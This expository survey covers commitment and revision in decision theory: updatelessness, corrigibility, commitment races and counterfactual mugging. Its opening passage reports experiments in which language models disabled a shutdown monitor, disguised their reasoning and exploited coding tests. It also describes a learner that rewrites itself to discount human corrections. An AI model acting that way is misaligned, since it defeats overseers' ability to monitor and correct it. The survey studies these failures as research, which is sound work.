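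Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to exploit the tests. When the models' goal was to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, because the transformation keeps whatever faults the original goal has. The experiment shows that models can follow the transformed goal when a prompt describes it, but Hudson did not test whether training would make them adopt it.

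An agent with no incentive to resist correction might still become impossible to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and gradually rewrites itself to give corrections less weight. If each rewrite halves that weight, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect after ten rewrites. The learner may still perform well and appear to update. Hudson's proofs don't cover this case, because in his model any update the agent accepts completely replaces its goal.

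## Deciding how much revision to allow

Hudson's corrigible agent accepts every update that arrives through its designated channels, while an agent that protects its utility function accepts none. An agent could also try to accept good changes and resist bad ones. Suppose that with probability *p*, the A/B agent's later preference for B reflects a discovery, such as a benefit of B that the earlier self overlooked. In that case, B is worth 12 by the standard the earlier self would use if it knew what the later self knows. Otherwise, the preference comes from corruption, such as an addiction, and B is worth 4.

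If the earlier self uses the device that forces it to take A, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it leaves the later self free to take B, it expects

$$12p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 8p$$

so free choice is better when *p* is above 5/8. The threshold is above one half because a corruption costs the agent 6 units compared with taking A, while a discovery gains it only 2. If the device were free, *p* would have to be above 3/4.

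The earlier self may also be able to set a rule that tells discoveries from corruptions, at least roughly. It could require the later self to wait a month and explain its reasons to a friend before taking B. Suppose such a rule costs one unit, lets through every discovery and a quarter of corruptions, and otherwise makes the agent take A. It is worth

$$12p + (1-p)\left(\tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac34 \times 10\right) - 1 = 7.5 + 3.5p$$

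| Chance of a discovery | Bind to A | Free choice | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 6.4 | 8.55 |
| 50% | 9 | 8 | 9.25 |
| 70% | 9 | 9.6 | 9.95 |
| 90% | 9 | 11.2 | 10.65 |

The rule is the best of the three when *p* is between 3/7 and 7/9 (about 43% to 78%). Outside that range, the agent is sure enough that checking isn't worth a unit. The rule also has to be fairly accurate. At *p* = 0.5, it does worse than binding if it lets through more than a third of corruptions, or if it lets through a quarter of them and also blocks more than a quarter of discoveries.

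### Commitment against flexibility

The earlier self often can't check the later self's reasons at all. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this problem for a person who expects both to learn something about her needs and to face temptation. She will divide a fixed sum between spending, *c*, and saving, *k*. How much she values spending depends on a taste θ, which only her later self will know. Her earlier and later selves want to maximise, respectively,

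$$E[\theta U(c) + W(k)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$$

where *U* and *W* are the utilities of spending and saving, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the more the later self neglects saving. Both selves agree that θ should affect how much she spends, so the earlier self would like to leave her some choice. But if the later self wants to spend a lot, this could be because θ is high or because β is low.

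No outsider can verify θ, so the earlier self can't sign a contract that fixes her spending for each value of θ. She can only remove some of her later options and let her later self choose among the rest, so she must decide which ones to remove.

Suppose she has $100, both utilities are logarithmic, and θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The earlier self wants her to spend about $44 if θ is low and $55 if it is high. If β is 0.9, the earlier self can get this result by allowing only those two amounts. When θ is low, the later self wants to spend a little more than $44, but it prefers $44 to $55 and so chooses the amount the earlier self wanted.

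With β at 0.5, the later self would spend $62 or $71 if free to choose, and it would take the $55 option whatever θ was. Amador and colleagues show that the earlier self should then not try to use what the later self knows, because β is below the ratio of the two tastes, 0.8/1.2. Getting the later self to choose differently when θ is low than when it is high would do more harm than good, so the best plan is to fix spending at $50.

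There are usually more than two possible tastes. Suppose θ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, with every value equally likely. A later self with taste θ makes the same choices as an earlier self would with taste θ/β. If β is 0.8, a later self with a taste of 1 acts like an earlier self with a taste of 1.25, which is within the possible range. But a later self with a taste of 1.3 acts like an earlier self with a taste of 1.625, which is outside it, so no possible taste would justify her choices. The earlier self therefore has nothing to gain by letting such later selves choose how much to spend.

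In this example, the best plan is to require a minimum level of saving and leave the later self free above it. The minimum starts to bind at the taste $\theta_p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p]$$

The right-hand side is the average taste among the later selves that the minimum constrains.

| β | Chance that the later self chooses freely | Minimum saving |
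|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | $42 |
| 0.8 | 50% | $44 |
| 0.6 | 14% | $48 |
| 0.5 | 0% | $50 |

As temptation grows, the earlier self sets a higher minimum amount of saving and leaves the later self less discretion, until there is none. The person can impose this minimum on herself by putting that much into an account she can't draw on until later. Amador and colleagues also apply the result to a constitution that caps spending by governments, which may know more about the need for public services but also like spending more than citizens do.

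A simple minimum is the best plan only if the probability of a taste doesn't fall too steeply as tastes rise. When it does, the earlier self can do better by also removing a range of middle options, which forces some later selves to spend less and others to spend more. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two of the original results by showing that the best plan can require the person to waste money, both when there are only two possible tastes and when there is a range of them. Including an option that wastes some money can help because a later self that doesn't need the option is less tempted by it.

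The A/B agent should ask which later preferences a discovery could justify. If nothing the earlier self could learn would make B better than A, then *p* is zero and it should bind itself. But this model assumes that the earlier self knows how far temptation will distort its choices. An agent that can't predict how its values may change can't plan with a single value of β.

### Keeping a promise while learning what one values

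An earlier plan may also be a promise to someone else. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, Zhang, Durfee and colleagues consider a robot that has promised to bring about some condition for its user by a certain time, with a probability of at least ρ. The robot doesn't know its reward function. It starts with a probability for each of several candidates and learns more as it acts, so it may later find that a different promise would have been better.

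Zhang and colleagues measure the robot's probability of success from the moment it made the promise. Suppose it promised to open a gate using a switch that works 70% of the time, and the switch fails on every attempt. The robot may now have no way to open the gate in time, but it has still kept its promise if it followed a policy that had a high enough chance of success when it made the promise. The robot can always keep its promise because doing so depends only on its own actions.

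The robot can plan in three ways. It can work out in advance what it will do after everything it might learn, which is best but very slow. It can plan once for its average reward and never revise the plan. Or it can make a new plan whenever it learns something, choosing only among policies that would have satisfied the promise from the start and that agree with what it has done so far.

Suppose the A/B agent has promised someone that it will take A with probability at least one half. A is worth 10. B is equally likely to be worth 12 or 4, and the agent will learn which before it chooses.

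| Method | If B is worth 12 | If B is worth 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for everything in advance | Take B | Take A | 11 |
| Revise within the promise | Toss a coin between A and B | Take A | 10.5 |
| Plan once | Take A | Take A | 10 |

The agent that plans for everything can take B every time it is worth 12, because it compensates by taking A the rest of the time. The agent that revises its plan considers only policies that each satisfy the promise on their own, so it has to give A a 50% chance even after it learns that B is better. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward from revising always falls between those of the other two methods or equals one of them.

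They also tested the methods on a simulated Mars rover that collects rocks and has promised to leave the area by a deadline. The rover got 1.9 to 3 times as much reward by revising as by planning once. Planning for everything was almost impossible, because even on a grid of nine squares with three rocks and six steps, the rover would have had to consider about 100 million belief states.

The robot's true reward function never changes in this model. The method therefore suits an A/B agent that is learning what B is worth, but it doesn't cover what an agent should do if it stops caring about what it used to value. In that case, the user would presumably still want the robot to keep its promise.

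### When the agent thinks of something new

The robot knows all its candidate reward functions from the start, but an agent may later think of a possibility it had never considered. This is called awareness growth, and it is a problem for updateless agents because their priors give no probability to things they haven't thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) distinguish two responses in *Open-minded updatelessness*.

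A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and carries on with its plan. This is dynamically consistent, but the plan may be bad or even impossible to follow. For example, a board game player might discover a rule that forbids their planned move.

An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then switches to whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior. It still doesn't condition on its observations, so its new prior describes how likely things were at the start.

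Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which one driver perfectly predicts what the other, Alice, will do. Alice sees the predictor's move before she makes her own. The predictor dares if it expects Alice to swerve in response, and swerves if it expects her to dare regardless. But with probability *p*(*C*), Alice instead faces a "crazy" opponent that dares whatever her policy is.

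| Alice's policy if the other driver dares | Against the ordinary predictor | Against the crazy one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p*(*C*) |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if *p*(*C*) is above 1/10. Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares. It occurs to her only then that some opponents might always dare.

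A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice first decides what probability she should have given crazy opponents at the start. If she settles on 50%, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. An agent that simply updated on what it saw would swerve in either case, because once the other driver has dared, swerving is worth −1 and daring leads to a crash worth −10.

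An opponent that seems crazy needn't be irrational. Macé and colleagues suggest that it might have made a commitment because of ideas about fairness that Alice hasn't thought of. To Alice, it would look just like an opponent that dares for no reason.

Open-mindedness also lets the ordinary predictor exploit Alice. If the predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy opponents and swerve, it will dare. Suppose *p*(*C*) is 20%. Open-mindedness lowers her payoff from 0 to −1 against the ordinary predictor, but raises it from −10 to −1 against a crazy opponent. By her new prior, she gains 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 unit on average, so open-mindedness is worthwhile even though the predictor exploits it.

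Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that can't be exploited in this way. An agent with this version revises its policy after awareness growth unless revising would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy that was acceptable before. In this game, Alice would have to dare, which is worth −2 by her new prior, while swerving is worth −1. No policy is both best by that prior and safe from exploitation. This can happen whenever an opponent gains by making an agent aware of something, and the agent's best response leaves it worse off against that opponent but better off overall across the opponents it might have faced. Macé and colleagues think the agent should choose the policy that is best by its new prior and accept some exploitation.

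This seems right as long as the revised prior is sound. However, an opponent could commit to an outlandish strategy to make Alice take such strategies seriously. If she then gives them too much weight because she has just encountered one, the opponent has in effect chosen her prior. She is protected only if she can estimate how likely the strategy was at the start without being influenced by having seen it.

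Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should work out its revised prior. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities the same. If Alice had thought the other driver was 60% likely to be cautious and 40% likely to be bold, and now gives a new type 20%, the old types would get 48% and 32%. But a new possibility can also change these ratios. If Alice learns that stunt-driving schools exist, she may think that bold drivers are more common than she had supposed.

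They also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. The A/B agent could ask which plan it should have made if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, but the answer depends on which utilities it uses. If it uses its later utilities, it will always take B, so the earlier plan doesn't bind it. If it uses its earlier ones, it will take B only if it has thought of something that makes B worth more than 10 by those utilities. This covers the discovery worth 12, but only if the agent can recognise that it has made a discovery.

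An open-minded agent may therefore have reason to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that it would want to do this only if open-mindedness takes more computation, might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or makes others treat it differently. Others might find it easier to predict an agent that never reconsiders, and so be more willing to give way to it.

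### Racing to commit first

If others give way to agents that never reconsider, an agent gains by committing first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could push agents to commit too early. His argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

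In Chicken, the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins. Being first depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. As Kokotajlo explains, agents learn about each other while making their own choices, and an agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of the others' commitments before making its own. An agent that thinks carefully about what others will do may discover that one of them has already committed, and will then want to give way.

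The earlier game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that if both drivers think first, they agree to swerve and get 3 each. If one commits to daring while the other is still thinking, the first gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit at once, they crash and get 0. When the other driver has a probability *q* of thinking first, committing immediately is worth 4*q* and thinking is worth

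$$3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

so committing is better if *q* is above one half. A driver has most reason to be hasty when it expects the other to be careful. If each gives the other a 60% chance of thinking first, both expect 2.4 from committing and 2.2 from thinking, so both commit and they crash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they fight an all-out war that neither can call off.

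Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this would commit sooner than would otherwise be best. They have a motive to think for longer, but also a motive to commit before others do. When they commit, they may therefore know less than we do about some of the relevant matters. They would be better off collectively if everyone waited, but each gains by going first.

People rarely get into serious races of this kind, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't actually commit himself to anything. An artificial agent might be able to bind itself by changing its code. It might also be able to prove this to others more easily than a person could, and have less reason to worry about its reputation. But Kokotajlo isn't certain such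 races will be a big problem, and he hopes any agent that falls for the argument for committing immediately would be too foolish to do much harm.

Open-minded updatelessness would reduce the harm from haste. An agent could commit early to the policy that is best under whatever prior it later thinks it should have had, and keep thinking about which possibilities that prior should include. The two agents in Kokotajlo's example could then reconsider when they learned that others define bullying differently. But this doesn't remove the race to commit. An agent that reconsiders can be exploited, as Alice can, and an agent that expects this may prefer a commitment it can't revise.

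### Paying forever on one coin flip

An agent can have reason to revise its prior even without awareness growth. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) argues that an updateless agent can have trouble learning even about possibilities it has always known. It starts with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega flips one fair coin, which lands against you, and then asks you for $100 every week. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that you would have paid.

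By your prior, a policy of paying in any given week is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and this is as true in the hundredth week as in the first. An agent using UDT therefore pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 for the benefit of a world that it has known all along isn't the actual one. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time would start to feel foolish. He expects them to feel even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, since that digit could never have been different.

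A second example shows how a far-fetched world can affect what an updateless agent does in the actual one. Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there admire agents that update, and they will reward you if your policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is large enough, UDT tells you to refuse on Earth, even though you can see that you aren't in Lizard World.

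The probability of Lizard World needn't be near 50%. In the version of counterfactual mugging with $10 and $100, paying was worth $45. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, a reward of slightly under $45 million is enough to cancel this out. An agent needs a broad prior to be able to learn about any world it might be in, and a broad prior contains many such strange worlds. Demski therefore thinks it is misleading to say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging. It pays if its prior matches the description of the problem and contains nothing else that matters. A realistic agent would have had to learn that it was facing the problem, and UDT may prevent it from acting on what it has learned.

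He proposes two conditions to describe what is missing. Let $P_0$ be the agent's prior and $P_n$ that prior updated on the first *n* observations.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility by $P_n$.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the prior $P_{f(t)}$, where *f*(*t*) grows without limit.

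Learning-UDT requires the agent's later decisions to be right by its original prior and by every updated version of it. This is impossible with Omega's single coin, because paying every week is best by $P_0$ and refusing is best by any prior updated on the result of the toss. An agent can meet the condition only if its prior limits how much one possible world can go on affecting another. Demski leaves open whether a prior can do this and still be broad enough to learn from.

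Eventual Learning is easier to satisfy, since the agent only has to update on each fact sooner or later. Suppose an agent updates on everything it learned more than 52 weeks ago and is updateless about the rest. With Omega's single coin, it pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200 and then stops. But if Omega flips a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying whenever it loses the flip, because the latest result is always too recent to update on. This behavior is close to what Demski wants, since he has slow learning in mind. Eventual Learning alone doesn't guarantee it, because an agent that updates on everything immediately also satisfies the condition.

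In both the 52-week agent and the N-step commitment that Pitis proposed for changing preferences, the past controls the agent's decisions for a limited time, and the length of that time is arbitrary. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent could also limit what it gives up for other possible worlds by treating its hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Demski credits this idea to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. The resulting policy may still be the best one under some fixed set of probabilities, but those probabilities depend on the bargain, so they might not assign 50% to each side of a "fair" coin.

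In Demski's example, you have $500 and Omega will come five times. The two hypotheses are that the coin landed for you and that it landed against you. You make the number of payments that maximises the product of your final amounts of money under the two hypotheses. This is the Nash bargaining solution if the disagreement point is $0 for both.

| Payments | Wealth if you won the toss | Wealth if you lost it | Product |
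|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under the Nash solution, the best number of payments is two, because each further payment takes a larger fraction of what is left in the losing case and adds a smaller fraction in the winning one. An agent that maximised expected wealth would pay all five times, because each payment raises the average by $4,950.

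As in any bargain, the result depends on the disagreement point. If failing to agree means refusing Omega and keeping $500 in both cases, any payment leaves the losing hypothesis below its disagreement payoff, so you never pay. Demski acknowledges this difficulty. The hypothesis that wins the toss cannot compensate the one that loses, so the losing hypothesis would agree to pay only as part of a larger bargain in which it sometimes benefits.

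Bargaining might also explain why an agent should mostly ignore Lizard World. A fair bargain might not give much to a hypothesis that requires large sacrifices in every other world. Demski presents all this as a rough idea that still needs work.

### Whether updating leads to self-modification

Demski then imagines a critic who says that UDT departs from the best action in the actual world only when it has a good reason to, and that Demski's learning conditions require the agent to ignore that reason. The critic argues that if the agent updates, it will be dynamically inconsistent and will want to become one that doesn't update. The critic adds that if the agent instead adopts a prior that rules out Lizard World, it is deluding itself, unless such worlds really are impossible.

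If the 52-week agent trusts its prior, the critic is right about it. Before the toss, the agent expects to lose $4,950 for every week after the first 52 in which it will refuse to pay, so it would pay a lot to remove its habit of updating.

Demski replies that nobody has shown that an updateless agent would not modify itself either. At the time, he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. He and his co-authors have since sketched some, but these theorems assume that the agent keeps judging policies by the same prior. Demski thinks that an agent with a broad prior might well modify itself, because it could see, as he can, that it has a learning problem. The prior may give the agent a reason to obey the lizards, but he denies that this makes it a good reason.

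The critic objects that an agent must trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski answers that you can trust someone else's beliefs more than your own without knowing what they are. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate because he has seen more evidence, and she may think the same of her own later beliefs. The critic replies that Alice can treat those beliefs as evidence when she learns them, without changing her prior. But to plan for this, she would need a prior that covers every set of beliefs she might come to have. Those beliefs may be at least as complicated as her present ones, and she may not have room for them all.

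Demski doesn't want his argument to depend on a lack of room, because the critic could then say that UDT is still the ideal and updating is only a practical substitute. He asks the critic to imagine building an AI that uses UDT. We know exactly which utility function to give it, but we have only narrowed the prior that represents our own beliefs down to two candidates. The AI will be able to find out which is right.

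Suppose one candidate prior gives Lizard World a 50% chance and the other gives it none. If the AI is updateless about which candidate is right and mixes them equally, it gives Lizard World 25%. It may then make enormous sacrifices to please the lizards even after finding out we never believed in them. The critic agrees that the AI should update on which prior is ours. Demski says we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to use, so we should be willing to revise ours as we learn more.

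This answers the charge that any updating is irrational, but it doesn't tell an agent which changes of belief to treat as corrections to its prior. Demski still wants the agent to pay for a while after it learns how Omega's coin landed, which is a fact about the world. But he wants the AI to change its policy when it finds out which prior is ours, and therefore which prior it should have had. He thinks some condition must separate the two cases, but he doesn't claim to have found it. He suggests that it has to do with which beliefs an agent endorses, and that this requires a standard for judging priors beyond whether they turn out accurate.

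His argument also takes the utility function as given. We could adapt it to an A/B agent that is unsure which utilities it endorses and expects its later self to know better. The earlier self should then let the later one revise the plan, for the same reason that we should let the AI work out which prior is ours. But this assumes that the later self has something to find out. If the agent's tastes have merely changed, the change is neither "discovery" nor "corruption", and the earlier self has no *p* to compare with 5/8.
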